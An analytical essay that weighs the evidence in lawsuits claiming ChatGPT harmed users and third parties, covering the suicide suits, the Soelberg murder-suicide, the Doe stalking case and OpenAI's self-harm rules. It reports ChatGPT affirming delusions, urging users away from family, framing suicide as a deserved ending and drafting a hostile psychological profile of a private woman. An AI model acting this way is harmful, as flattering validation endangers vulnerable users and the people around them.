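Hanna-Riikka Roine, Anne Sigrid Refsum and Jill Walker Rettberg study narrative at the University of Bergen in Norway. They read published chatbot conversations as a critic would read a novel, paying attention to the roles the user and the chatbot take on. They start with a New York Times journalist's long exchange with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, then discuss Allan Brooks and the five deaths in the ChatGPT suits, chiefly those of Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin.

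The central idea of Roine and colleagues is "affirmative narration". In improvised theater, the "yes, and" rule means that an actor accepts what a partner has offered and adds something new. Roine and colleagues argue that chatbots follow a "yes, and yes" rule, accepting and extending the user's idea but never adding the resistance that keeps a scene under control. Chatbots extend the idea with what the scholars call masterplots, familiar story patterns such as the lone inventor or the misunderstood hero. The user becomes a character in the story, often without noticing that it has begun.

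The scholars find three recurring features in the suicide cases. ChatGPT repeatedly assures the user that it is present. It told Enneking, "I'm here. No pretense. No false hope. Just truth." It also encourages the user to distance themselves from other people, which the scholars compare to the way online groomers separate children from their families. Finally, it turns the user's despair into a story in which a lonely fighter struggles bravely and reaches a beautiful and deserved end.

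The assurances are the best supported of these, because the scholars can quote them. But the scholars go too far when they write that such lines recur in "all the chats cited in the complaints". They quote assurances to Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking, but none to Amaurie Lacey. Their only evidence on Ceccanti is a sentence in which his wife's lawyers allege that ChatGPT led him to believe it was a being called SEL that he could free from "her box". It is unclear from that sentence who first proposed that SEL was conscious. Ceccanti may have suggested it and ChatGPT agreed, which would be sycophancy, or ChatGPT may have claimed it unprompted, which would be worse.

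The comparison with grooming describes the effect of the chats better than their cause. A groomer wants something from a child and plans how to get it. The scholars suggest that ChatGPT learned the pattern because its training data "most likely" contains conversations of that kind, but they don't test this. Like the plaintiffs, they also write that chatbots learned to use masterplots because developers train them to maximize engagement. A close reading of chats cannot confirm this, since a model that had learned only to agree warmly could produce the same lines.

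The story arc needs the most caution, because a complaint also tells a story. Roine and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers "have constructed a narrative" from the logs by choosing excerpts that support their arguments. They give a similar warning about Brooks, who became an advocate for a group that campaigns on chatbot harm and probably chose which conversations to show. If a lawyer's account starts with homework and ends with a death, it will show a decline regardless of what happened in between. The complete log might also include weeks of conversations about video games and recipes.

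Zane's last conversation is better evidence for the arc, because the whole transcript is in the court file and nobody had to arrange it. In it, ChatGPT did describe his night as a story nearing its end. He invited some of this by calling the conversation an "unorthodox eulogy" and saying he loved it, and ChatGPT went along. A sensible person would have refused, and the scholars' idea of a partner who always says yes explains well why ChatGPT didn't.

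### How many independent observations?

The same lawyers wrote all seven complaints, so the similarities between them are weaker evidence than seven independent accounts would be. Hearing from each plaintiff separately would help show whether their accounts agree.

TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis* reports that the complaints in these suits repeatedly describe the harm as "not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case". It also reports that each plaintiff first filed without a lawyer but gave the law firm's address. The amended complaints list the lawyers' names.

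Some passages were plainly carried over from one document to another. The Shamblin complaint refers to "vulnerable minor users like Zane", who was 23. It also accuses OpenAI of collecting data about his "actual suicide attempts", although its account of his life describes no earlier attempt. Both details fit Adam Raine, a minor who had described four attempts to ChatGPT. The Raine and Shamblin complaints also both dismiss hotline numbers as "surface-level safety responses". In the memorandum that accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's order, the lawyers ask California's Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, to coordinate the cases. The memorandum lists wrongful death among the claims of Hannah Madden, who is alive. The lawyers' web pages on Lacey and Shamblin both report that "Hannah's case" joined the coordinated proceeding.

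Lawyers often reuse text, and a copied paragraph about negligence doesn't cast doubt on a quoted chat. But readers can't count the lawyers' own descriptions seven times. The same legal team blamed "heightened sycophancy" in all seven complaints, so that is one opinion.

The Tech Justice Law Project helped prepare and file the first complaint in *Raine*, though Edelson PC is now the family's only counsel. In the memorandum, the project's lawyers write that the suit "built in large part" on their findings and claims in *Garcia*, the Character.AI case. So the argument that a chatbot's design isolates a user and deepens his despair passed from *Garcia* to *Raine* and then to the seven suits.

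The lawyers also chose which cases to bring. In November 2025 they told the Judicial Council that they were investigating dozens of other potential claimants. A firm with that many will sensibly start with the cases that fit its theory, so those cases will resemble one another even if the full set does not.

Survey statisticians have a formula for observations that come in clusters, such as pupils from one school. If *r* is the average correlation between *n* observations, together they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Seven suits would be worth seven independent observations if the correlation were 0, 1.75 if it were 0.5, and one if it were 1. Nobody has measured the correlation between these suits, and the formula doesn't correct for lawyers having chosen the sample.

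How many independent sources the seven complaints count as depends on the claim. For the claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to manipulate people, they amount to little more than one source, because the same lawyers drew the same inference each time. For a claim about chatbots in general, they provide evidence about only one model, GPT-4o. For the claim that GPT-4o wrote certain kinds of things to distressed people, the shared model is not a weakness, because testing that claim requires repeated trials of the same model. It is then useful to compare the chats themselves for similarities.

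### The same lines to different people

Some of ChatGPT's messages to Zane Shamblin closely match its messages to Adam Raine. It wrote "I'm not going anywhere" to Adam and, in June 2025, twice wrote "i'm not goin anywhere" to Zane. It wrote to both that it was still listening. It also wrote that Adam did not owe his parents his survival, and that Zane did not owe his mother a birthday text. In messages to both, it used the phrase "escape hatch" for the thought of suicide.

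The parallel between Enneking and Zane is more persuasive because it is odder. ChatGPT's line to Enneking about "no pretense" and "no false hope" ends in "just truth". To Zane it wrote, "no scripts. no passing the mic. just me and you." The two lines share hardly any words, but in both ChatGPT denies things in short fragments and then offers intimacy with a phrase that begins with "just". Far fewer people use that construction than say "I'm here" to a friend in trouble.

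Lawyers can choose which lines to print, but they didn't write these. The users also could not have copied one another. The deaths fell between April and August 2025, and the Raines made their son's chats public only on 26 August. Adam lived in California, Zane in Texas and Enneking in Florida, and nothing in the published record suggests that they knew of each other.

The differences between the chats also suggest that the assurances came from ChatGPT rather than the users. ChatGPT wrote to Enneking in plain, polite English, with lines such as "I care about you and your well-being", and to Zane in slang. It apparently adapted its style to each user but gave both similar assurances. If the users had been the source of both the style and the assurances, the assurances would probably have varied as much as the spelling.

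This is good evidence of a tendency in GPT-4o, and the lawyers' editing would not easily explain it. It is weaker evidence that the tendency caused the harm. A model trained to comfort people may write "I'm not going anywhere" to thousands of users who are upset about an exam and feel better after reading it. The same lawyers were also searching very long logs for the same few things, and finding a phrase twice in tens of thousands of messages is less surprising than finding it in two short chats.

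The four cases that later joined the coordinated group offer another check. In one, Stephanie Gray sued over the death of her son Austin. According to Courthouse News, she alleges that ChatGPT suddenly claimed to know Austin better than he or anyone else did. That closely matches ChatGPT's statement to Adam Raine that it had seen all of him. Gray filed after the Raine excerpts had been in the news for months, so they may have influenced her description. Dated messages from her son's log would avoid this problem.

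For a proper comparison, someone could take every reply in the complete logs that followed a mention of the user's family, remove the names, and ask readers who don't know how the cases ended whether each reply encouraged contact or silence. If most replies to Zane encouraged contact and the lawyers had found the exceptions, the readers' answers would show it. The cases are now before one judge, so the parties may soon have what they need for this test.

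### Coordinated proceeding No. 5431

On 14 November 2025, eight days after filing, the lawyers asked the Judicial Council to coordinate their seven cases and *Raine*. California's Code of Civil Procedure allows coordination when cases in different courts share a common question of fact or law and having one judge hear them all would serve the ends of justice. This standard is fairly easy to meet. The lawyers cited a 1992 appeal over some 600 breast-implant suits, in which the judges favored coordination even though the implants had different makers and designs.

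The request gave the lawyers a reason to make the cases look alike. They listed the users' ages and some variation in the claims, then told the council that "[t]here are no other, appreciable differences". In their summaries, they attribute "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight users, including Adam Raine, though his parents' complaint describes despair, not delusions. The lawyers also say that all the users had the same version of ChatGPT, but OpenAI changed GPT-4o during this period and withdrew one update in April 2025.

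According to the memorandum, all the harms arose in or after April 2025. If that is right, the timing could point to something in the product that spring, or it could reflect who was looking for a lawyer that autumn, since families usually contact one soon after a loss.

Judge Stephen Murphy heard the request on 30 January 2026 and granted it on 3 February. By then the group had grown from eight cases to twelve. On 2 January the court had received notice of the suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother, and it received notices of three more suits in the week before the hearing. Murphy left out a thirteenth suit, by Taylor Rose Knowlton, because the lawyers had listed it only in a spreadsheet they emailed to the court. Press counts vary. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) refers to an initial batch of ten, but Murphy's order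 names twelve.

OpenAI could support coordination without accepting the plaintiffs' account of the chats, because a defendant also benefits from having one schedule and one judge to persuade. OpenAI had separately asked for a stay, with a hearing set for 19 February, but Murphy canceled the hearing because his order already froze the cases. The freeze probably set back the Raine family the most, since theirs was the oldest of the ChatGPT cases and OpenAI had already answered their complaint.

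Under the order, the cases will mostly share the work before trial. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses for the first eight cases. Every family could use an engineer's testimony about how GPT-4o handled talk of suicide, but whether the chats caused Zane's death, or Amaurie's, would still need separate proof. The order does not require a joint trial, and it does not decide whether ChatGPT is defective or whether it caused any death.

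The group has kept growing, and some of the newer cases depart from the pattern. In May 2026 Paul Hebert, who founded a recovery group and wrote a book about dependency on AI, filed a suit as related to the proceeding. According to Tech Observer, his suit differs in focus from the cases about psychosis and alleges that OpenAI failed to respond to four "suicide notifications" in 2025. A company's records can confirm how it handled reports, without anyone having to interpret tone.

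Some suits in the coordinated proceeding still share lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix reported in October that Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before adding four that month. If all sixteen joined the coordinated group, they would make up about half of the 33 suits that a local outlet counted in December.

Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. As of early December 2026, there was no public trial date and no public ruling from him on whether the complaints are legally sufficient.

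## Suits by people whom a chatbot user harmed

In most of the suits so far, the plaintiff was the user or a close relative who could often get into the account. Someone whom a user stalked or attacked usually didn't have the password, may not have known that the chats existed, and has no obvious right to read them. The victim's lawyers have to work from what the user showed to other people, what the police found, or what they can make the company hand over.

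### The chats that Soelberg posted

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in early August 2025 at the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI that December, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*. The bank also sued OpenAI's business partner, Microsoft, alleging that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release despite knowing that safety tests had been cut short.

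Part of the log was public before any lawyer quoted it, because Soelberg had posted several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through his conversations (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). He chose those passages himself, when he apparently believed what ChatGPT was writing to him.

Soelberg made the videos with no lawsuit in mind, so they are unlikely to be tailored to a legal claim. But he thought he had uncovered a conspiracy, which gave him reason to film the replies that agreed with him and little reason to show any reply that told him to see a doctor. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's own estate, says he talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. An hour of video can show many hours of chat, because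 scrolling is faster than typing, but most of the log is probably still unseen.

The bank's lawyers nevertheless claim that ChatGPT never suggested he speak to a mental health professional. They also say that OpenAI refused to give the estate the full chat history. Without it, they can say only that they found no such advice in the part they saw.

The videos are much better evidence of what ChatGPT did write. According to Collins and colleagues, ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg that his printer was spying on him, that his mother was watching him, and that she and a friend had tried to poison him. It also told him that he was not mentally ill and that he had been chosen for a divine purpose.

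The assurance about his sanity may have done the most damage. Agreeing about the printer supported one false belief, but telling him he was well protected all of them, because it ruled out the explanation that a relative or doctor would offer. The talk of a divine purpose also made the beliefs harder to shake. The bank's lawyers quote ChatGPT as writing, "They're not just watching you. They're terrified of what happens if you succeed." On that view, he was being watched because he was important, so any sign of surveillance would confirm his importance.

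It is less clear whether the suspicion of his mother began with Soelberg or with ChatGPT. The bank's lawyers write that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed of Stein-Erik's delusional thinking" and built on it, which implies that the ideas began with him. Elsewhere they write that it "told him his mother was surveilling him", which suggests that the chatbot raised the subject. The messages Soelberg typed just before those replies would show whether the chatbot introduced the idea or agreed with it, as Joe Ceccanti's messages would for his belief that ChatGPT was conscious.

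In the suit, the lawyers summarize many of ChatGPT's replies as a "single, dangerous message", that Soelberg could trust nobody except ChatGPT. The wording is the lawyers' own, though it is easy to mistake for a line from the chat.

Collins and colleagues report that the public chats contain no specific conversation about him killing himself or his mother. According to Courthouse News, Lyons nonetheless claims that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill his mother. Lyons's lawyers may have seen chats that the public has not, or they may be inferring the encouragement from ChatGPT's validation of his beliefs. The inference isn't absurd, because a man who believes that his mother is trying to kill him has a motive for violence even if nobody suggests it. But showing that a chatbot urged an act takes different evidence from showing that it endorsed a belief.

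Adams never used ChatGPT, so she never accepted its terms. In *Raine*, OpenAI argued that the user had broken the rules, but here it could make that argument only about her son. The bank's difficulty is persuading a court that OpenAI owed a duty of care to someone who was not its customer.

### Who controls a dead user's chats

In the statement that Collins and colleagues quote, OpenAI gave no reason for withholding the full chat history. A spokesperson called the case "incredibly heartbreaking", said the company would review the filings, and described its work on recognizing distress. In *Raine*, OpenAI cited the sensitivity of the chats when it filed the transcripts under seal. Sensitivity is a reason to keep chats from the public, but the other side's lawyers can still read sealed transcripts. OpenAI also complained in *Raine* that the family's excerpts needed more context, and Adams's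 estate says the company refused to give it that kind of context.

A better argument for the refusal is that the bank was asking for someone else's chats. OpenAI's terms of use generally treat the user as the owner of what he types and what ChatGPT writes back. After Soelberg's death, his rights would pass to his own estate, which Lyons administers, while the bank represents his mother. Lyons therefore has a stronger claim to the log, though owning a text doesn't automatically oblige a company to hand over its copy.

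Nearly every state, including Connecticut, has adopted some version of a uniform law on dead people's digital property. It lets an executor obtain the content of a dead person's electronic communications if the person consented, for example in a will, or if a court orders it. The rules for other digital files are looser. Legislators wrote the law with e-mail in mind, and it is unclear which rule applies to chatbot conversations. A chat with a bot resembles a diary more than a letter, because no second person expected it to stay private. But Soelberg's chats contained many accusations against his mother, her friend and others, who have privacy interests too.

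A lawsuit can bypass much of this, since discovery lets a plaintiff demand evidence that she doesn't own. Adams's case joined the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, where Judge Murphy froze new discovery motions in February 2026. Lyons's suit is in federal court. A federal court can put a suit aside in favor of a similar state case only in "exceptional" circumstances, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Judge Seeborg let Lyons's suit continue and accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. His decision left Lyons free to seek the log on a separate schedule.

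### Doe v. OpenAI: evidence from an inbox

The user in *Doe v. OpenAI* is a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur who became convinced in 2025 that he and ChatGPT had invented a cure for sleep apnea. His former girlfriend, who is suing as Jane Doe, says he used ChatGPT to write psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, so nobody has decided whether he is guilty. Doe sued on 9 April, the day after a judge ordered his release.

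Doe's lawyers say in a footnote to her *Complaint* that she has no direct access to the user's chat logs. They rely on documents that ChatGPT wrote and he sent her, his descriptions of his chats, e-mails he copied to her, and changes she noticed in him. They also filed much of this material. *Declaration of Jane Doe* (Doe, 2026) gives a two-page account under penalty of perjury, with seven exhibits attached. Readers can therefore compare many of the lawyers' statements with the documents behind them.

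Reporters are most likely to repeat the claim that ChatGPT told the man he was a "level 10 in sanity". In the exhibits, the phrase appears in an e-mail he wrote to Doe on 2 August 2025, in which he says that ChatGPT "scores me" that way. ChatGPT may well have written it, but the e-mail is only his account of a chat, and a man in a delusional state may not report one accurately.

In the same e-mail, he writes that ChatGPT "used to tell me I was metabolically broken" and that it changed its assessment after "thousands of hours" of his input. This may be more useful than the score. If he is right, the model's replies contradicted him at first and later agreed with him, which would fit OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Doe's lawyers reprint the passage as proof that he had put ChatGPT's judgment above everyone else's, but they don't discuss the earlier disagreement.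 The log would show when the replies changed and what he had written to change them.

The exhibits also complicate Doe's account of her own advice. She swears that in July 2025 she urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and seek help. In the attached message of 28 July, she urges him to get an outside perspective, but she also asks him to paste a prompt into his AI and have it analyze his state of mind. "Use the tool you trust," she writes. This was reasonable to try with someone who no longer listened to people, and she may have told him at another time to stop using ChatGPT. But a defense lawyer would bring up the message, which the complaint does not mention.

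### Reports written by ChatGPT

One exhibit contains printouts of ChatGPT pages that show two reports about Doe almost in full, with the names blacked out. Readers can therefore see what a whole answer looked like, which is rare in these cases.

The first report accuses Doe of misusing psychiatric language. It lists labels she had supposedly applied to the man, including bipolar disorder, schizoaffective disorder and anosognosia, the inability to recognize one's own illness. ChatGPT evidently had information that someone close to him thought he was seriously ill. It turned this into a charge of "covert psychological abuse" against her, and offered measurements of his breathing and metabolism as evidence that he was well. Such measurements can't rule out a delusion. The report is better evidence of sycophancy than a quoted phrase, because it contains both the warning and ChatGPT's response.

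The second report blames the breakup on Doe's anxiety about her reputation and her mother. Its last line offers the user "a PDF version for distribution". This helps Doe's case, because he later distributed such reports, but her lawyers don't quote it. It may have been a stock closing offer, but ChatGPT was offering to help circulate a hostile psychological profile it had just written of a private person. The line also makes it harder to argue that he wrote the report himself, because few people would add a chatbot's closing offer to their own work.

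The printouts don't include the messages he typed to get the reports. The lawyers blame ChatGPT for embellishing them with details such as "Strict Mode" and an hourly rate of $3,000, but he could have asked for those details. The second report lists a blacked-out name and the "Analytical AI Framework" as its authors, and a banner on the pages labels them user-generated content. The exhibit shows that ChatGPT produced false and damaging claims about a real person, but not how much of each claim he supplied.

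Readers can check one figure from a report that Doe did not attach. Her lawyers write that ChatGPT gave her a final score of 26 percent across twelve dimensions of behavior. In November 2025, five months before she sued, Doe complained to OpenAI about a score of 31.2 out of 120. That is exactly 26 percent, which is good evidence that the lawyers took the figure from a real document.

### The suspended account

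On 28 August 2025 OpenAI shut down the man's account for activity it classed as "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company rejected the appeal that afternoon, saying it would consider no further requests. The next day it apologized and wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access. He e-mailed these messages to Doe, along with his angry replies.

The documents support this outline well, but several statements in the complaint go further than the material attached to her declaration.

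| Statement by Doe's lawyers | Exhibit or sworn statement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o made him feel that it was "natural to look over your shoulder" | He uses these words himself in his e-mail of 2 August |
| OpenAI restored the account "two days later" in one heading, "one day later" in another | About 22 and a half hours separate the refusal of his appeal from the e-mail restoring access |
| A human member of the safety team decided that the ban was a mistake | The e-mail came from a no-reply address and was signed "The OpenAI team" |
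| He used ChatGPT to encode a threatening message | Doe swears that he sent an encoded message, but not that ChatGPT encoded it |
| OpenAI promised to take "appropriate action" on her report | OpenAI described what it does when it finds a violation |

Some of the lawyers' statements may still prove true. ChatGPT could have written about looking over his shoulder in a document that Doe didn't attach. The heading about two days may refer to how long he was locked out, since he complained on 31 August that he still couldn't get in. OpenAI's records would show who restored the account and why.

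The lawyers' use of two conversation titles also doesn't fit their own dates. In their introduction, they write that when OpenAI reviewed the account in August, it contained one title about expanding a "violence list" and another about calculating fetal suffocation. Doe knows of the titles from a screenshot he sent her around 25 September. Later in the complaint, the lawyers cite the same titles as evidence that he got worse after OpenAI restored his account. Both claims could be true only if the titles already existed in August and he was still using those conversations in September, which the complaint doesn't establish.

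The title about suffocation was probably less sinister than it sounds. The exhibits include a list of about a hundred of his files, several of them on his theory that pregnant women with sleep apnea deprive their babies of oxygen, and the calculation was most likely part of that theory. Nothing in the files points to a similar explanation for the other title.

The weapons flag could have been a false alarm for a similar reason. In an e-mail to OpenAI, the man guessed that a technical word ChatGPT had chosen for his work had triggered the ban. His guess is plausible, because writing about breathing shares some vocabulary with writing about airborne hazards. Doe's lawyers argue that his later arrest confirmed the flag, but a charge of making bomb threats in January can't show what he was discussing in August.

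If the flag was mistaken, OpenAI was right to withdraw the accusation about weapons. But anyone who reviewed the account carefully should have noticed that the user was in a mental health crisis. His e-mails were also alarming. After a support employee gave him advice on logging in, he answered in capitals that he needed help very fast, called it a matter of life or death, and said he was writing papers too fast to read them. The suit would be stronger if it relied less on the flag and more on how the company handled those messages.

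### What OpenAI knew, and when

A quoted chat can show what ChatGPT wrote but not what anyone at OpenAI knew. E-mails to and from the company are much better evidence of that. On 13 November 2025 Doe wrote to OpenAI's safety and support addresses, copying the FBI and the San Francisco police. She named the man, called him her stalker, described the reports, and asked for a permanent ban. She also asked OpenAI to preserve the previous seven months of his data. Her lawyers leave out this request when they describe the message, though it may matter a great deal because she had no copy of the log.

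OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing the information, but could not discuss action against another user "for privacy reasons". The reply proves that the report arrived and that a person or an automated system responded to its contents, but leaves open whether anyone investigated. Doe says she heard nothing more and that the man kept his access.

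The exchange also undercuts OpenAI's defense in the press. The company said it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was, in Bloomberg Law's words, "first informed of the situation". But OpenAI had written to Doe about the man's conduct almost five months earlier, so its statement is accurate only if "the situation" means something newer, such as his arrest or release.

Doe's lawyers say that OpenAI should also have warned the people named as targets in his chats. California's Supreme Court imposed a comparable duty on psychotherapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), after a patient told a therapist that he intended to kill a woman and later did. But a therapist hears the threat in person and is trained to assess it. To warn anyone, OpenAI would have to read more of its enormous number of conversations, many of which are fiction or idle anger. Doe's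 case doesn't require such a broad duty, because she had already told the company who was in danger.

The day after she sued, her lawyers requested an emergency order that would cut off the man's access to ChatGPT and make OpenAI check that he had not opened new accounts (*Ex Parte Application for TRO*, 2026). On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May and to give her lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. She was to receive the logs within eight days of suing, whereas Adams's estate had been refused chat logs before it sued. The difference probably has more to do with the danger than with any settled rule about who may read another person's chats.

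The man was not a party to the case and could not object. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), Eugene Volokh asks whether a court could cut off someone's Gmail on the same basis, and whether it matters that the user cannot assert his own free speech rights. The same concern applies to the log, since lawyers for a woman he allegedly threatened were to receive his private conversations. OpenAI was the only party in court that might have defended his privacy, and it had its own interests to protect.

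### The Florida State University suit and Gates

Tiru Chabba died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, who represents his estate, filed a *Complaint* in federal court in Tallahassee against OpenAI and Phoenix Ikner, the man charged with the shooting. Unlike Doe and the estate of Soelberg's victim, she is suing both the company and the user.

Chat logs can also become available through a criminal case. Police can get them from a suspect's phone or, with a warrant, from the company, and Florida's public records law opens much of the evidence that prosecutors give to the defense. But prosecutors select excerpts too, and they look for signs that the accused planned the crime. Joshi's lawyers need passages in which ChatGPT influenced Ikner. A message in which he already seems determined would help the prosecution and also help OpenAI argue that the chatbot changed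 nothing. Lawyers can't easily find out from Ikner what he meant, since he may refuse to answer questions in the civil suit that could incriminate him.

Press reports can make the causal claim sound settled. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that Florida's attorney general plans a subpoena after a gunman's "alleged use of ChatGPT led him to carry out a mass shooting". The word "alleged" applies only to his use of ChatGPT, which a log can easily confirm. The article states as fact that this use led him to shoot people, which is much harder to establish.

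*Gates v. OpenAI* starts from a weaker position because prosecutors dropped the criminal case for insufficient evidence. Dropping the case did not establish that the accused person is innocent. A civil suit can still succeed because the plaintiff has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, and discovery may produce chats the prosecutors never had.

The plaintiff still has to prove that the user, who has not been convicted, committed the crime he is accused of, and that ChatGPT contributed to it. If the evidence made the first claim 60 percent likely, and the second 60 percent likely given the first, each would meet the civil standard of "more likely than not," but the chance that both were true would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over how juries should handle this. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot helped cause a crime should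 consider the chance that both claims are true.

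## What company records and state lawsuits add

A chat log can show what ChatGPT wrote to a person in distress. Outsiders need OpenAI's own records to learn why the company trained it to write that way and who there knew of the danger, and they have seen very few. Discovery in the suits over harmful conversations has so far made almost no internal OpenAI documents public. Most of those suits were only a few months old when Judge Murphy froze new discovery motions in February 2026. The Character.AI cases got further, but they settled before trial, and the public got only a heavily redacted filing and a few sworn statements.

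Lawyers have therefore based their arguments about OpenAI's motives on other material, such as the rules it publishes for its models, its blog posts, remarks by former staff, and records from unrelated lawsuits.

### Records from other cases

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission. At a three-week trial in Oakland in spring 2026, lawyers showed the jury emails, diary entries and text messages, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Witnesses, including two former board members, described concerns about Sam Altman's truthfulness. The jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge had made clear that she didn't want a debate about the dangers of AI, so the trial is a poor source on how ChatGPT treats suicidal users. But it suggests how much internal evidence the ChatGPT lawsuits could make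 public if one reaches a jury.

The copyright case in New York produced 20 million chat logs, but a protective order covers them. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explains that the magistrate judge wanted even the logs that contained none of the plaintiffs' work because they could show what ChatGPT produces across a broad range of requests, which matters to OpenAI's fair use defense. A bereaved family could make a similar argument for obtaining a sample of ordinary conversations about distress, to compare with the conversation at issue in their lawsuit.

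Evidence from one suit can also be used in another. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raine family's lawyers cite a June 2025 hearing in the copyright litigation, where OpenAI explained that it trains its models to stop rather than give certain answers. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT stop in Adam's conversations too. OpenAI's explanation is good evidence that it can train a model to refuse, though a request for song lyrics is easier to recognize than a hint about suicide.

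The key company record in the lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada may be OpenAI's decision to close the shooter's account. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 and then died by suicide. OpenAI had closed her first ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violent content. It did not tell the police because it judged that the material did not show an imminent and credible risk, and she later used a second account. The province, a school district and private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California.

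OpenAI asked the court to keep the ChatGPT conversations sealed. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley allowed it to seal only practical details about weapons and one person's name, and ordered the plaintiffs to file the rest publicly by 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI had cited a Canadian police investigation, a federal law on stored communications, and privacy in British Columbia, but no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, and British Columbia opposed it.

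The closed account is strong evidence that OpenAI noticed something wrong eight months before the shooting. Whether it judged the danger correctly remains in dispute. Anyone who reads the chats now will know that a shooting followed, unlike the people who assessed them in June 2025.

### The rules on self-harm

In October 2025 the Raine family's lawyers added to their complaint an allegation that OpenAI had removed a safeguard for suicidal users from its rulebook so that people would use ChatGPT more. They say the company did this in two steps, in May 2024 and February 2025. The rules are public, so anyone can compare them with the lawyers' account.

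| Date of rules | OpenAI's text on self-harm | The lawyers' description |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | Refuse "any discussion of suicide or self-harm" |
| 8 May 2024 | Do not encourage or enable self-harm; let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and don't "change or quit the conversation" | No more refusal rule; ChatGPT must stay in the conversation "no matter what" |
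| 12 February 2025 | Same ban, under its own heading; advise immediate help in imminent danger; "never change or quit the conversation" | Self-harm is no longer disallowed, and ChatGPT need only take care |

The 2022 rule is narrower than the lawyers claim. In the passage they reproduce, OpenAI lists self-harm, along with hate and malware, as a kind of inappropriate content that a user might request. A boy who writes that he feels suicidal is not requesting such content. Fortune (2023) also described the guidelines as covering users who "request inappropriate content". The lawyers' version also conflicts with OpenAI's statement that it has trained its models since early 2023 to steer people who want to hurt themselves toward help. Chats that users saved in 2023 could settle the point by showing what ChatGPT did.

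The May 2024 rules appeared in OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of what the company now calls its Model Spec. They ban encouraging or enabling self-harm and include an example in which ChatGPT refuses a request for suicide methods. The lawyers acknowledge this in one paragraph, writing that the Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests". Sixteen paragraphs later, they write that OpenAI eliminated the rule requiring refusal of any discussion. Both statements can be true only if "discussion" means talk about suicidal feelings, which the 2022 passage did not require ChatGPT to refuse.

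The lawyers also write that OpenAI banned encouragement "only after" it had told ChatGPT to remain in the conversation. In the draft, the ban comes first, among the rules, which developers and users cannot override. The instruction to remain comes later, among the defaults, which they can override, and OpenAI follows it with a reminder of the ban.

In the February 2025 revision, OpenAI (2025) moved the ban into a section called "Take extra care in risky situations". The ban carries the label "Platform", the highest level in OpenAI's ranking of instructions, and the refusal example beneath it is longer than before, so the move did not give ChatGPT permission to help anyone harm themselves. The lawyers argue that OpenAI now "merely" asked for caution, and they quote a neighboring paragraph from that section about trying to prevent imminent harm. They mention the surviving ban in the next paragraph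 but dismiss it as ineffective.

The lawyers have a stronger point about the instruction to stay in the conversation. By using the word "never", OpenAI left no exception for a conversation in which ChatGPT's own replies had become part of the danger, as they allegedly had by Adam's last weeks. OpenAI evidently meant to stop ChatGPT from abandoning people. In one of its examples of a bad reply, ChatGPT tells a suicidal user that it doesn't feel comfortable and would rather talk about something else, which is sensible to forbid.

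In another criticism, the lawyers seem to confuse two versions of the Spec. They blame the hurried launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 for a rule against ChatGPT asking users what they intended. But in the 2024 draft, OpenAI tells ChatGPT to ask clarifying questions when a request is very unclear. The wording that fits the lawyers' complaint is in the February 2025 revision, in a passage about illicit behavior.

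### From a rule to a reply

The lawyers write as if the Spec were software, and call the February revision a "reprogramming". OpenAI's 2024 draft describes the Spec as guidance for researchers and for the people who prepare data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A new rule of this kind affects ChatGPT's replies only once OpenAI has trained a model on it. OpenAI also wrote that it had not yet used the draft in its current form, though parts came from earlier guidance. So the draft, published on 8 May, probably did not shape the model launched on 13 May. The instruction to stay could be older than the lawyers think, or OpenAI could have trained GPT-4o on it later, and the company's training records would show which.

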